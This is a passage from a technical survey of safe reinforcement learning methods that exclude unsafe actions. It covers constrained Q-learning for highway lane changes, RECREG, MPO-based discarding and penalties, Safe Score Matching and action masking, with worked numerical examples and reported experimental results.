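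Kalweit and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method converges to the best deterministic policy under the constraints. This version alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the best safe actions. The proof does not cover the version they tested, which learns from samples with neural networks.

*Interpretable Multi Time-scale Constraints in Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020), another version of the same work, used the traffic simulator SUMO. Every two seconds, the agent chose to keep its lane, move left or move right, while a conventional controller handled its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The reward was 1 minus the relative difference between actual and desired speed, so driving at 80% of the desired speed earned 0.8. The agent had to avoid unsafe lane changes, keep right when there was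 a gap of at least ten seconds, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds.

Every method trained for 2.5 million updates on the same 500,000 recorded steps of random lane changes. The controller that made the recordings obeyed only the safety rule. The constrained update could still use this data because it can learn the value of a forbidden action while leaving that action out of the maximum.

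The results cover ten training runs per method, in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles. The constrained learner was the only one that obeyed every rule at every step. It also drove fast and varied least between runs. The agent with the late check did not change lanes in any run. Kalweit and colleagues also tried two penalty methods, with 50 random settings each. These agents either drove fast and broke many rules, or broke few rules and drove slowly.

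The experiment provides little evidence about crashes. The penalty agents also drove with the safety check on, so the difference in violations between the methods comes from breaking the keep-right and lane-change rules. The setup also treats staying in lane as always safe, so the agent always has at least one safe action.

Kalweit and colleagues then trained the method on HighD, a set of 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted about 20,000 steps and 5,000 lane changes. In the simulator, the resulting agent matched the one trained in simulation with 20 to 40 vehicles, but the two differed more in heavier traffic. It also outperformed the late-check agent, even though that agent had trained in the simulator.

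### RECREG: learning the safe set at the same time

The driving agent got its safety rule from a ready-made planner. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead learns which actions are safe while learning the task. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the chance of ever breaking the safety rule. It allows an action if the chance of breaking the rule is below a threshold, assuming the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. Recovery RL, by contrast, estimates danger under the combined behaviour of its two policies, including the task policy's mistakes.

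The task estimates follow what Goodall and Belardinelli call a safety-aware Bellman operator, a rule that turns one table of estimates into the next:

- new Q(s, a) = average of r + γ · max over all actions a′ of Q(s′, a′), if a is safe in s
- new Q(s, a) = 0, if a is unsafe in s

The maximum is again taken over all actions, but unsafe ones now have a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so an unsafe action can at best tie with a safe one. The agent breaks ties in favour of the safe action. In the branching example, the fork's two actions have values of 0 and 1, so the fork has a value of 1, as it does with the constrained update.

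The proof of convergence compares two tables of estimates that differ by at most D in any entry. After one application of the operator, the unsafe entries are zero in both tables. The safe entries contain the same rewards plus γ times next-state values that differ by at most D, so they differ by at most γD. With γ = 0.99, 500 applications reduce any initial difference to less than 1% of its size. Every starting table therefore converges to the same final table.

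The final table also gives the best values that any policy using only safe actions can achieve. The operator takes a maximum over safe actions where such a policy takes an average, so the table's values are at least as high as that policy's true values. The policy that always picks the safe action with the highest entry achieves the table's values.

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and rewards that are bounded and never negative. If rewards can be negative, the tables still converge, but possibly to the wrong values. For example, if every step earns −1, a safe action might be worth −5, and an unsafe action, valued at zero, would look better. Media Streaming, one of the tests in the RECREG paper, gives a reward of −1 whenever the agent fills a data buffer quickly. RECREG still kept 96.1% of episodes safe there, against a target of 96%, probably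 because it also blocks unsafe actions at execution. The Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium also gives negative rewards, whenever the robot moves away from the goal. Taking the maximum over the safe set, as Kalweit and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

The best policy under the restriction can also earn a lower return than the overall risk limit would allow. In one test, the agent is allowed to fail in 5% of episodes, which last up to 400 steps. An even split allows a risk of 0.0125% per step, which rules out even one shortcut with a 1% risk. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an even split is usually too cautious and describe a way to carry unused risk forward.

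### While the safe policy is still learning

Early in training, the backup policy is poor. If RECREG could measure the backup policy's risk exactly, the set of allowed actions would be too small but never too large, as with a weak fallback in a rollout check. The update would zero out some good actions until the backup policy improved.

The risk estimates are also learned, and can be too high or too low. If an unsafe action is accepted early on and earns a high reward, the task policy may keep proposing it. RECREG therefore moves an action's task value towards zero each time it rejects that action, without executing it.

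Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task estimates still converge to the same final table, because the safe and unsafe labels are wrong only for a finite time and later updates remove the effect of the early mistakes. Among other conditions, every danger must show up within a fixed number of steps, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, which is awkward for a safety method. The safety guarantee holds from the first step only if the designer supplies the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes.

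Mini Pacman, a game with 8,124 states, shows how much this knowledge can matter. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating a piece of food and must avoid a ghost in at least 99% of episodes.

| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| RECREG, exact probabilities given | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| RECREG, probabilities estimated from data | 0.063 | 98.4% |
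| RECREG, risk learned without a model | 0.912 | 89.4% |

Enforcing safety does not reduce return when the probabilities are known exactly. The version that estimated them lost almost all its return and still narrowly missed the safety target, while the version without a model kept most of its return but was much less safe. The lost return here comes from errors about which actions are safe, rather than from the constraint.

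Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for camera images and continuous actions on top of DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a simulator of its environment. This version trains its task policy for reward alone and discards unsafe actions only at execution. Compared with plain DreamerV3 on PointGoal1, it reduced the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005 and the return from 22.2 to 17.3. On the more crowded PointGoal2, it reduced the violation rate from 0.188 to 0.021, but the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9.

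### Learning only from safe behaviour

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) try to avoid dangerous experience altogether. They start with a behaviour policy that they assume stays within safe states. It can be a hand-built controller with added randomness, or a network that imitates recordings of safe behaviour. It doesn't have to perform well, but it must vary its actions enough to explore. All the training data come from this policy or from the safe recordings.

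The learner therefore never sees an unsafe action go wrong, and nothing in the data corrects the network if it overrates an action outside the behaviour policy's habits. An ordinary maximum would pick out exactly such errors. Lim and colleagues replace the ordinary target with

r + γ · λ · ln(sum over actions a′ of b(a′ | s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′) / λ))

Here b(a′ | s′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes a′ in s′, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. The formula is a softened maximum that gives less weight to actions the behaviour policy rarely takes, and λ sets how closely the learner must stick to that policy's usual actions.

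Suppose a familiar action has a probability of 0.99 and an estimate of 5, while an almost untested one has a probability of 0.01 and an estimate of 8. The ordinary maximum is 8. With λ = 1, the formula gives about 5.2, so the untested action has little effect. With λ = 0.1, it gives about 7.5, so the untested action largely determines the result. The method therefore reduces the influence of unfamiliar actions but doesn't remove them.

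This caution is useful if the estimate of 8 is an error. But if the action is safe and really is worth 8, the learner undervalues it just as much and has little or no data to correct the mistake. The return given up is the difference between the return of the best safe policy and that of the best policy the learner can find among the actions its behaviour policy usually takes. In the branching example, if the controller always went up and took the safe exit, the learner would get +1 and have no data about the +2 on the lower branch.

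Lim and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step for up to 500 steps. They counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. When the agent could only push left or right, the method learned to balance the pole for the full episode, while most of the comparison methods failed or were unstable. With continuous forces and a behaviour policy learned by imitating recordings, the method was too conservative and earned a low return, while some comparison methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data.

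In FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid with holes to avoid, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy, and both eventually outperformed that policy. But FrozenLake is an easy test of whether a learner avoids untested actions. Its rewards are never negative and the estimates for actions that lead into holes stayed at zero, so those actions could not look better than the safe route.

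### Why continuous actions make the maximum hard

With three possible lane changes, a learner can estimate the value of each, discard the unsafe ones and take the highest remaining value. A grid with 21 settings for each of the Point robot's two controls has 441 combinations, which is still manageable. For Ant's eight joint controls, the same grid has about 38 billion, and the learner has to find a new maximum for every example in every training batch.

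Starting from one action and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the estimate takes less computation, but it can get stuck at a local maximum. Removing unsafe actions makes this search harder. Suppose a robot faces a forbidden patch and its reward critic scores a turn u as 1 − u², so driving straight ahead, with u = 0, looks best. Only turns of at least 0.3 to either side avoid the patch. This splits the safe actions into two separate ranges, and a search that starts in one can't reach the other without crossing the unsafe actions between them. The best safe actions, which score 0.91, are also right on the boundary, where a small error by the safety critic could let an unsafe action through.

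Random sampling can reach both pieces, but it may miss a small safe set. If only 1% of actions are safe, 100 random samples contain no safe action about 37% of the time. Lim and colleagues instead sample from the behaviour policy, which makes safe actions easy to find but keeps the learner close to that policy.

Another option is to design the Q-function so that a formula gives its best action directly, as Wang, Chan and de La Fortelle (2018) did in *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Automated Lane Change Maneuvers*. Finding the unconstrained maximum then takes little computation, but the formula may return an unsafe action, as it would in the patch example, where the peak is at u = 0.

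*Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways* (Mirchevska, Hügle and colleagues, 2020) shortens the list of actions instead. A conventional planner generates a few good manoeuvres for the current traffic, and the learner chooses among them. In the SUMO traffic simulator, this performed better than four alternatives, including an agent with a fixed set of lane-change actions. The learner can't choose a manoeuvre that the planner doesn't propose, even if it is safe and rewarding.

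Most continuous-control methods train a policy network to propose high-value actions instead of searching for them, so they must also exclude unsafe actions from that network's update.

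## Dropping unsafe actions from the policy update in continuous control

In continuous control, the policy network usually outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution for each control, and the agent samples its action from these distributions. Some algorithms improve the policy using only a few sampled actions, so a simple way to discard unsafe actions is to remove them from the sample and train the policy on the rest.

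### Learning from weighted samples

The standard algorithm of this kind is Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), published in 2018 for tasks without constraints. Each update has five steps:

1. Take a batch of states from the agent's recorded experience.
2. In each state, draw K actions from the current policy. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use K = 20.
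3. Score each action with the reward critic, which gives Q(s, a).
4. Give each action the weight exp(Q(s, a) / η), and divide the weights in each state by their sum.
5. Train the policy network to make these actions more probable, in proportion to their weights.

The temperature η sets how strongly the weights favour the best actions. With η = 2, an action whose estimated return is 2 points higher than another's gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight. The algorithm chooses η so that the weighted distribution stays close to the current policy. The last step fits the policy to the weighted actions by ordinary supervised learning. If nothing else limits the change, the new mean of the bell curve is the weighted average of the sampled actions.

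Discarding changes only the fourth step:

- weight = exp(Q(s, a) / η), if the action's estimated risk is at or below the threshold
- weight = 0, if the estimated risk is above the threshold

As in a safety filter, a critic whose estimates barely vary does little harm here unless they are all above the threshold.

Discarding unsafe actions from the policy update also corrects the value estimates, but with a delay. In MPO and similar methods, the reward critic estimates the return under the current policy instead of assuming the best next action. In the branching example from Q-learning, its estimate for the upper branch is 3 only while the policy takes the forbidden route at the fork. Once the policy has learned to take the safe exit there, this estimate falls to 1, and the policy can then learn to choose the lower branch, worth 2.

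### Five sampled actions

Suppose the algorithm draws five actions in some state, with η = 2 and a risk threshold of 0.10. These invented numbers show the share of the weight that each action gets under three rules:

| Action | Estimated return | Risk | Ordinary weights | Unsafe actions discarded | Risk penalised, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.40 | 61.9% | 0% | 23.0% |
| B | 8 | 0.05 | 22.8% | 76.6% | 48.7% |
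| C | 6 | 0.15 | 8.4% | 0% | 10.9% |
| D | 5 | 0.02 | 5.1% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| E | 3 | 0.01 | 1.9% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| **Weighted mean return** | | | **8.82** | **7.17** | **7.62** |
| **Weighted mean risk** | | | **0.273** | **0.042** | **0.136** |

Discarding A and C lowers the mean return from 8.82 to 7.17 and the mean risk from 0.273 to 0.042. Discarding A causes the whole loss of return. Discarding only A would give a mean return of 6.91 and a mean risk of 0.066, so discarding C as well improves both. A looser threshold may not increase the return, because the actions it adds may be both risky and mediocre.

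The last column subtracts 10 times the risk from each estimated return before computing the weights, as a Lagrangian method would. This keeps more return than discarding does, but leaves about three times the risk. Raising the multiplier λ from 10 to 40 also lowers the mean risk to 0.042, but reduces the mean return to 6.64. The heavier penalty shifts weight from B to D and E because B is slightly riskier, whereas all three pass the threshold and their differences in risk have no further effect.

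That comparison is a little unfair to the penalty, because discarding also moves the policy further from the previous one. With a lower temperature, η = 1.1, the penalty at λ = 50 gives the same mean return (7.17) and mean risk (0.042) as discarding. For a single update, a threshold and a heavy enough penalty can have almost the same effect.

The penalty and the threshold respond differently when the estimates change. If A's estimated return were 20 instead of 10, a penalty with λ = 10 would give it 98% of the weight, while the threshold would still give it none. An error in the safety critic can affect the threshold more. If the critic scored A's risk at 0.09 instead of 0.40, A would pass the threshold and its weight would rise from zero to 68%. With the penalty, the same error would raise it from 23% to 58%. Discarding therefore protects fully against dangerous actions that the critic scores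 above the threshold, but not against those it scores just below.

### The forerunner: a penalty inside the weights

The penalised weights in the example come from a method that predates the discarding methods discussed below. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended MPO to tasks with a cost budget by giving each sampled action the weight

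exp((Q(s, a) − λ · C(s, a)) / η)

Here C(s, a) is the safety critic's estimate of future cost. Every sampled action keeps some weight. Rather than adjusting λ gradually, Liu and colleagues compute λ and η afresh at every update by minimising

λ · d + η · κ + η · E[ln E[exp((Q − λ · C) / η)]]

where d is the cost limit and κ limits how far the weighted distribution may move from the current policy. The inner average is over sampled actions and the outer one over states. The function is convex, so it has no false minima to get stuck in, and a standard solver can find the best pair of numbers.

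The result satisfies the budget on average if the critics are accurate. In the five-action example, limiting the mean risk to 0.10 would require λ to be about 14 with η = 2. The mean return would then be 7.30, slightly more than with discarding, but the policy would still choose A 13% of the time, and A has a 40% chance of failure.

Training the network is a separate step with its own limit on how far the policy may move. Liu and colleagues prove that if this limit is smaller than κ and the old policy satisfied the budget, then after a bad update the old policy is still within reach of the next one. They also bound the cost of the new policy, but the bound is loose, like the one for Constrained Policy Optimization. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on the network's movement, the permitted excess is about 1,500 times the largest expected change in cost from a single action.

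The experiments covered five tasks, which were custom versions of Goal, Button and Circle with Point and Car robots, with ten random seeds each. The method kept closer to the cost limit than Lagrangian versions of three algorithms that also learn from recorded experience, and its return stayed high. It also committed 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations in training before reaching a given return than the methods that learn only from fresh experience. Much of that gap probably comes from reusing data, which lets the agent learn in fewer steps and so gives it fewer chances to violate a constraint.

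Liu and colleagues also conclude that the method satisfies constraints in each state rather than only on average, because the upper quartile of its final costs was below the cost limit. This conclusion is too strong, because even if at least three quarters of the measured costs were within the limit, that still allows many unsafe steps. When they removed the limit on the network's movement, the Car robot failed to satisfy the constraint in the button task, and return fell in two other tasks.

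### How far discarding moves the policy

Both limits use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, averaged over actions drawn from the new distribution. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the current policy chooses a safe action with probability p. The simplest way to discard the rest is to set their probabilities to zero and divide those of the safe actions by p, so that they add up to 1 again. Every remaining action is now 1/p times as probable as before. The logarithm of this ratio is the same for all of them, so the average is

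KL = ln(1/p) = −ln p

| Probability of a safe action before discarding | KL divergence caused by discarding |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

Discarding the unsafe actions removes them while moving the policy as little as possible. If the method also reweights the remaining actions by their estimated return, that movement is added to the movement from discarding. In the five-action example, each sample represents a fifth of the policy and three remain, so discarding contributes −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Favouring B over D and E adds 0.42, for a total of 0.93. The ordinary weights, which discard nothing, move the policy by 0.54.

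In their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, Milosevic and colleagues limit how far the weighted distribution can move to 0.1 per update. Discarding 9.5% of the policy's probability would reach that limit and leave no room for improving return. The limit applies to the average over states, so an update could discard half of the policy's probability in one state out of seven if it changed nothing in the other six. Early in training, however, a policy may be mostly unsafe in most states.

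The limit exists because the critics learned from the old policy's behaviour, so their estimates become less reliable as the new policy departs from it.

Even if the weighted distribution excludes all unsafe actions, the policy network may keep sampling them for some time. In the same experiments, the mean of the bell curve could move by a KL divergence of at most 0.01 per round. For a single control, that is about 0.14 standard deviations, so moving the mean by two standard deviations takes about 14 rounds.

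### Moving towards safety in stages

A gradual alternative is to shift probability from unsafe to safe actions as fast as the limit on each update allows. Suppose only 10% of the policy's actions are safe and the limit is 0.1. If each update uses the full limit to improve safety, the safe share rises to 26%, then 46%, 69%, 88% and 99%, and a sixth update can remove the remaining unsafe actions. Discarding all the unsafe actions at once would require a single change of 2.30.

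Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) also improve safety in increments in *SafeMPO*, instead of projecting the policy straight onto the safe set, which contains the policies that satisfy the constraints. They first solve a substitute problem for an action distribution that does not have to be a neural network. The solution is guaranteed to move closer to the safe set. They then train the policy network to copy it. Their theory guarantees that incremental methods of this kind converge to the safe set.

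The guarantee doesn't limit violations during training. Mattick and colleagues report that the approach makes training more stable, particularly at the start, before the policy has learned where the constraint boundaries are. Even the simplest algorithm derived from their theory matched or outperformed highly tuned constrained methods in difficult test environments.

### When no sampled action survives

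If all K sampled actions exceed the risk threshold, their weights are all zero and there is nothing to train on. If each sampled action is safe with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^K. With 20 samples, it almost never happens when half the policy's actions are safe, but it happens in 12% of states when 10% are safe and in 82% when only 1% are.

Skipping such states would leave the policy unchanged where it is most dangerous. Drawing more actions, or drawing them from a wider bell curve, helps if a safe action exists but the policy rarely samples it. If the car is already too close to the obstacle to stop, no sample will be safe, and the update needs a different goal. Liu and colleagues' method handles this case without a special rule. When no distribution the update can reach satisfies the constraint, λ grows without limit, so reward stops mattering and the actions with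 the lowest constraint cost get the most weight.

*Safe Score Matching* makes the change of goal explicit. It uses a reachability value D(s, a) for the worst breach to come, which is positive if the action makes a breach unavoidable. The ideal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to:

- exp(α · Q(s, a)), if the state has safe actions and this is one of them
- 0, if the state has safe actions and this is not one of them
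- exp(−β · D(s, a)), if the state has no safe action

The first two lines repeat the discarding rule with α in place of 1/η. The paper proves that they define the best distribution over safe actions when the goal is high return plus some randomness. In the third case, the policy favours actions that minimise the worst constraint violation, such as full braking, but recovery is not guaranteed.

To apply this rule, the algorithm must determine whether a state has any safe action. It draws one action from the policy, makes seven slightly altered copies, and classifies the state as safe if the lowest D among the eight is zero or less. For a given safety critic, the search can misclassify a safe state as unsafe by missing a safe action, but it can't make the opposite mistake. The critic's values can be too high or too low. If their error never exceeds a known amount, lowering the threshold by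 that amount prevents unsafe states from being classified as safe, but the experiments kept the threshold at zero because such a bound is hard to establish.

The choice of candidates made a large difference on a task in which a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, had to settle at a target. The evaluation used 500 episodes:

| Actions checked per state | Final distance from target | Episodes with a violation |
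|---|---|---|
| 1 from the policy | 0.922 | 0% |
| 1 from the policy and 7 altered copies | 0.321 | 2.2% |
| 1 from the policy and 31 altered copies | 0.454 | 0% |
| 8 separate draws from the policy | 1.793 | 0.6% |

Drawing actions separately gave the worst distance because the draws clustered around the policy's most likely actions and missed less dangerous ones in between. Checking 32 actions instead of 8 removed the observed violations but moderately reduced precision. With 16 actions, the distance was 0.883, worse than with 8 or 32.

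### Fitting a policy to a safe set in two pieces

Discarding unsafe actions can also fail at the last step, when the network is trained to imitate the remaining actions. In the earlier example of a robot facing a forbidden patch, only turns of at least 0.3 to the left or right are safe. If the remaining samples are turns of 0.35, half to the left and half to the right, a bell curve fitted to them has a mean of 0, which is straight ahead, and a standard deviation of 0.35. About 61% of the actions drawn from this curve are unsafe, even though every action it was fitted to was safe.

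With a tight limit on movement, the policy would probably settle on one side before this happened, though it might be the worse side.

*Safe Score Matching* avoids the problem with a diffusion policy, which can represent several separate groups of actions. The policy starts from a random action and adjusts it in five steps, and a network chooses the direction of each step. The network learns to increase the estimated return if the current action is safe, and to reduce the worst breach if the state has no safe action. In a test with a simulated drone, the trained policy sometimes passed to the left of the obstacles and sometimes to the right, from nearly the same starting position.

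If the state has safe actions but the current one is unsafe, the formula's ideal probability is zero and the theory gives no direction to move in. The basic algorithm then gives the network no reward guidance, but the implementation for the drone and aircraft tasks pushes the action towards lower predicted danger. It therefore uses unsafe actions as starting points from which the network learns to find safer ones, rather than only leaving them out.

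The experiments covered two drone tasks and one in which a simulated F-16 had to hold a low altitude within its flight limits. Among methods built on cost budgets or reachability, *Safe Score Matching* had the smallest tracking error on the first drone task and the smallest final distance on the second, and it stabilised the F-16 most often. On the first drone task, where the target path repeatedly came close to the boundary, it also classified the fewest starting states as safe.

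Experiments on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a speed limit used another version of the training step, which weights 64 sampled actions instead of following the critics' gradients. Averaged over five seeds, discarding gave a return of 2,754 on HalfCheetah with 0.0 steps above the speed limit. A diffusion policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty gave a return of 2,695 with 42.0 steps above it, well over the 25 allowed. On Swimmer, a robot that propels itself through a fluid, discarding gave a return of 45 with 0.5 steps above the speed limit, compared with 49 and 6.5 for the penalty. Both methods stayed within the allowed number of steps on Swimmer, so discarding may have lost a little return because its rule was stricter than the task required. Lagrangian weights can also fail. In two of five HalfCheetah runs of a reachability method that relies on one, the weight fell to about zero and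 the policy then broke the speed limit at almost every step.

A further comparison helps to separate the effect of discarding from that of the diffusion policy. It used a version of CarGoal1 in which the layout stayed the same in every episode:

| Policy | How it handles unsafe actions | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Discards them | 36.10 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion | Lagrangian penalty, limit 0 | 36.34 | 1.27 |
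| Diffusion | Lagrangian penalty, limit 5 | 36.25 | 1.58 |
| Gaussian | Lagrangian penalty, limit 0 | 29.01 | 5.67 |
| Gaussian | Lagrangian penalty, limit 5 | 30.89 | 8.25 |

The diffusion policies did far better than the Gaussian ones, while discarding unsafe actions instead of penalizing them made little difference. On this task, most of the advantage seems to come from the policy type, although the Gaussian and diffusion versions also used different training algorithms. The discarding method still had a violation in 6.5% of episodes. Multiplying or dividing α or β by four left between 92.7% and 96.7% of episodes free of violations and lowered the return by at most 2%, so the method doesn't need careful tuning of either.

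### Discounting the future after a violation

Milosevic and colleagues keep all the sampled actions and change the reward critic instead. They multiply both the current reward and everything that follows it by a factor k, which depends on the size c of the current violation:

Q(s, a) = k · (r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]), with k = exp(−b · c)

If there is no violation, k is 1 and this is the ordinary equation. With b = 0.9, the highest value in the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, a violation of size 1 gives k = 0.41. The agent gets only 41% of the credit for that step and all later ones, and only 17% after a second such violation. This is equivalent to treating each violation as if it could end the episode, with k as the probability of continuing. The simulation itself continues, so the agent still collects experience of what happens after a violation.

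The policy update is the same as in MPO, except that it uses the reduced estimates. Suppose a safe action has an estimated return of 8, and an unsafe one has an estimated return of 10 but involves an immediate violation of size 1. With η = 2, ordinary weights would give the unsafe action 73% of the pair's total weight. The violation reduces its estimated return to 4.1 and its share to 12%. Discarding it would reduce the share to zero. If its estimated return were 20 before the reduction, it would be 8.1 afterwards, and the unsafe action would get slightly more weight than the safe one. Milosevic and colleagues state that the method discourages violations but doesn't prohibit them, so it provides no guarantee about individual actions.

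The reduction also has the wrong effect on negative rewards. Multiplying an expected future return of −10 by 0.41 raises it to −4.1, so the agent gains from breaking the rule. RECREG has the same problem when it sets the value of unsafe actions to zero. Milosevic and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, so they add 0.1 to every reward in Safety-Gymnasium, where some are. The agent collects this constant in full only while it avoids violations, so a larger constant also makes the agent more careful, much as a larger Lagrangian weight would.

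This approach suits limits that an untrained agent can hardly avoid breaking. One experiment trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk with little effort while staying within limits on speed, joint forces and the impact of each step. A rule that discarded every action outside these limits might leave an untrained agent with nothing to learn from. Here, b rose from zero to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps, so early violations carried little penalty. Average violations fell to near zero. At its best, the approach matched human recordings about as well as a method designed for this purpose, scoring 62.9% against 64.6%. It reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the specialised method, but with only three runs each, this is weak evidence about learning speed.

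The method is less suited to a fixed cost budget, because later violations in a bad episode barely count. Suppose one episode in ten contains 100 violations of size 1 and the others contain none. With b = 0.9, the average chance of surviving the imagined terminations is about 90%. If the bad episodes contained 1,000 violations each, that chance would still be about 90%, although the average cost per episode would rise from 10 to 100.

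Milosevic and colleagues tested versions based on MPO and on Soft Actor-Critic, another standard algorithm, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Both greatly reduced violations compared with unconstrained MPO and kept a competitive return. The MPO version was usually more cautious and varied less between runs, but the Soft Actor-Critic version sometimes achieved a higher return. Neither met the cost limit of 25 within a million steps on the CarButton and PointGoal tasks. After 3 million steps on PointGoal, the Soft Actor-Critic version reached a return of 18.1 and an average cost of 23.3, with a standard deviation of 11.4 in the cost, so some runs were probably still over the limit.

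## Sampling only from the safe actions

Letting the agent choose only among actions that pass a safety check, often called action masking, is stricter than removing unsafe actions from an update. If the check is right, the robot never takes an unsafe action.

### Drawing until an action passes

The simplest version is rejection sampling. The agent draws an action from its policy and draws again if the safety critic's estimate for that action exceeds the risk threshold. If the policy puts probability p on actions that pass this test, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, which is two when p = 50% and 50 when p = 2%. The number varies widely between steps, and with p = 2%, about one step in 20 needs more than 150 draws.

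A robot that has to act many times a second can't keep sampling actions indefinitely, so practical methods limit the number of draws. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, for example, allow 100. If none of the sampled actions is judged safe, these methods usually take the one with the lowest estimated risk, which may still be unsafe.

### SQRL: failing first where it does no harm

A safety critic is of little use as a mask until it has learned from failures. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces SQRL, which first trains a policy and a safety critic on an easier task where failures are acceptable, for example in a simulator. It then fine-tunes the policy on the real task, using the critic to mask actions. A Lagrangian penalty in the policy update also makes the policy less likely to propose actions that the mask would reject.

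During pre-training, the agent picks actions that score just below the risk threshold, because these give the most information about where the boundary lies. The critic learns only from recent episodes in which the mask was active, because data from poor early policies would make it overestimate risk.

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, called "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements could take a narrow bridge between two lava pits or a longer route around them. In the second, the four-legged robot Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered hand practised quarter turns of a cube before attempting larger ones.

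| Task | Failures during fine-tuning | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk spider | About 1% | High, as with the other methods |
| Minitaur | About 5%, against roughly 15% without the critic | Rose faster and more steadily than without the critic |
| Cube | Fewest drops of any method | Good, but lower than without the critic |

On Minitaur, the mask helped learning because a fall ended the episode, and the unmasked agent's return dropped sharply whenever it tried a policy that made the robot fall. On the cube task, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the lower return to an overly strict mask. When no action passed, the agent took the least risky one, which typically kept the robot stable but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

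The failure rates exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for Minitaur and a million for the cube, compared with 500,000 steps of fine-tuning. The comparison methods had the same pre-training, so the ranking is fair, but SQRL partly moves failures into pre-training, where they are harmless, instead of preventing them.

The risk threshold also affected the route in the drunk spider task. The agent went around the pits with a threshold of 0.05 and between them with a threshold of 0.2.

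A theorem guarantees that the discounted chance of failure stays below the threshold throughout fine-tuning if the critic is exact, pre-training covered every state and action the agent will meet, and the agent can avoid failing on the next step from every state that is not a failure. The default settings also limit how far ahead the guarantee is useful. With a threshold of 0.1 and a safety discount of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps scores only 0.08 and passes the check, while a Minitaur episode lasts 500 steps.

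### Three masks for a safe set with a known shape

Rejection sampling only requires checking whether each sampled action is safe. If a method can compute the whole safe set as a geometric shape, the agent can sample from it directly.

Suppose a drone has two rotors, each with a control between −1 and 1, and it tips over if the controls differ by more than 0.2. The safe actions then form a diagonal strip covering 19% of the square of possible actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) describes three masks that could restrict actions to such a strip.

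The ray mask shrinks the whole action range to fit the safe set. It keeps each proposed action's direction from the centre of the safe set and scales down its distance, so that the edge of the full range lands on the edge of the safe set. The unsafe proposal (0.5, −0.5) becomes (0.05, −0.05), while (0.5, 0.5) stays the same because the strip reaches the corner of the square in that direction. The mask also changes actions that were already safe, such as (0.1, −0.1), which becomes (0.01, −0.01). The drone can still take any safe action, but the policy has to propose a different one to get it.

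The generator mask has the policy choose inside the safe set from the start. For the strip, the policy outputs three numbers, β₁, β₂ and β₃, each between −1 and 1, and the drone executes

(0.9β₁ + 0.1β₂, 0.9β₁ + 0.1β₃)

The two controls differ by 0.1(β₂ − β₃), which is at most 0.2, and every action in the strip comes from some choice of the three numbers. This works for zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding line segments together. More complicated shapes need more segments, and the policy needs one output per segment.

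The distributional mask truncates the policy by setting the probability of unsafe actions to zero and scaling up the rest. This gives the same distribution as rejection sampling with no limit on draws. Stolz and colleagues sample from this distribution with a random walk inside the safe set. Each step picks a random direction and draws a new point along that line, weighted by the policy's probabilities. They take N³ steps for N controls, or 8 for two controls and 216 for six.

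All three masks require the set of safe actions to be convex, which means that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. The robot in front of a forbidden patch has two separate ranges of safe turns, so the designer would have to give up one of them, possibly the one with the higher return.

### Why the normalising constant matters

For a safe action, the truncated policy's probability is

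π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s)

The normalising constant Z(s) is the total probability that the original policy gives to safe actions, so it equals the p of rejection sampling. It changes whenever the policy changes, and therefore adds a term to the gradient that policy gradient methods use:

∇ log π_safe(a | s) = ∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z(s)

These methods multiply this gradient by the action's estimated return and average over the actions taken. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only positive actions are safe, and every safe action has a return of 10. Moving the mean can't improve the return, so the gradient should be zero. The first term is the action minus the mean, which averages 0.80 over the safe actions. Without the second term, the gradient would be 10 × 0.80 = 8, and the update would move the mean to the right. The second term is also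 0.80 and cancels the first on average. If every return were −10, the update without the second term would move the mean to the left, making safe draws rarer.

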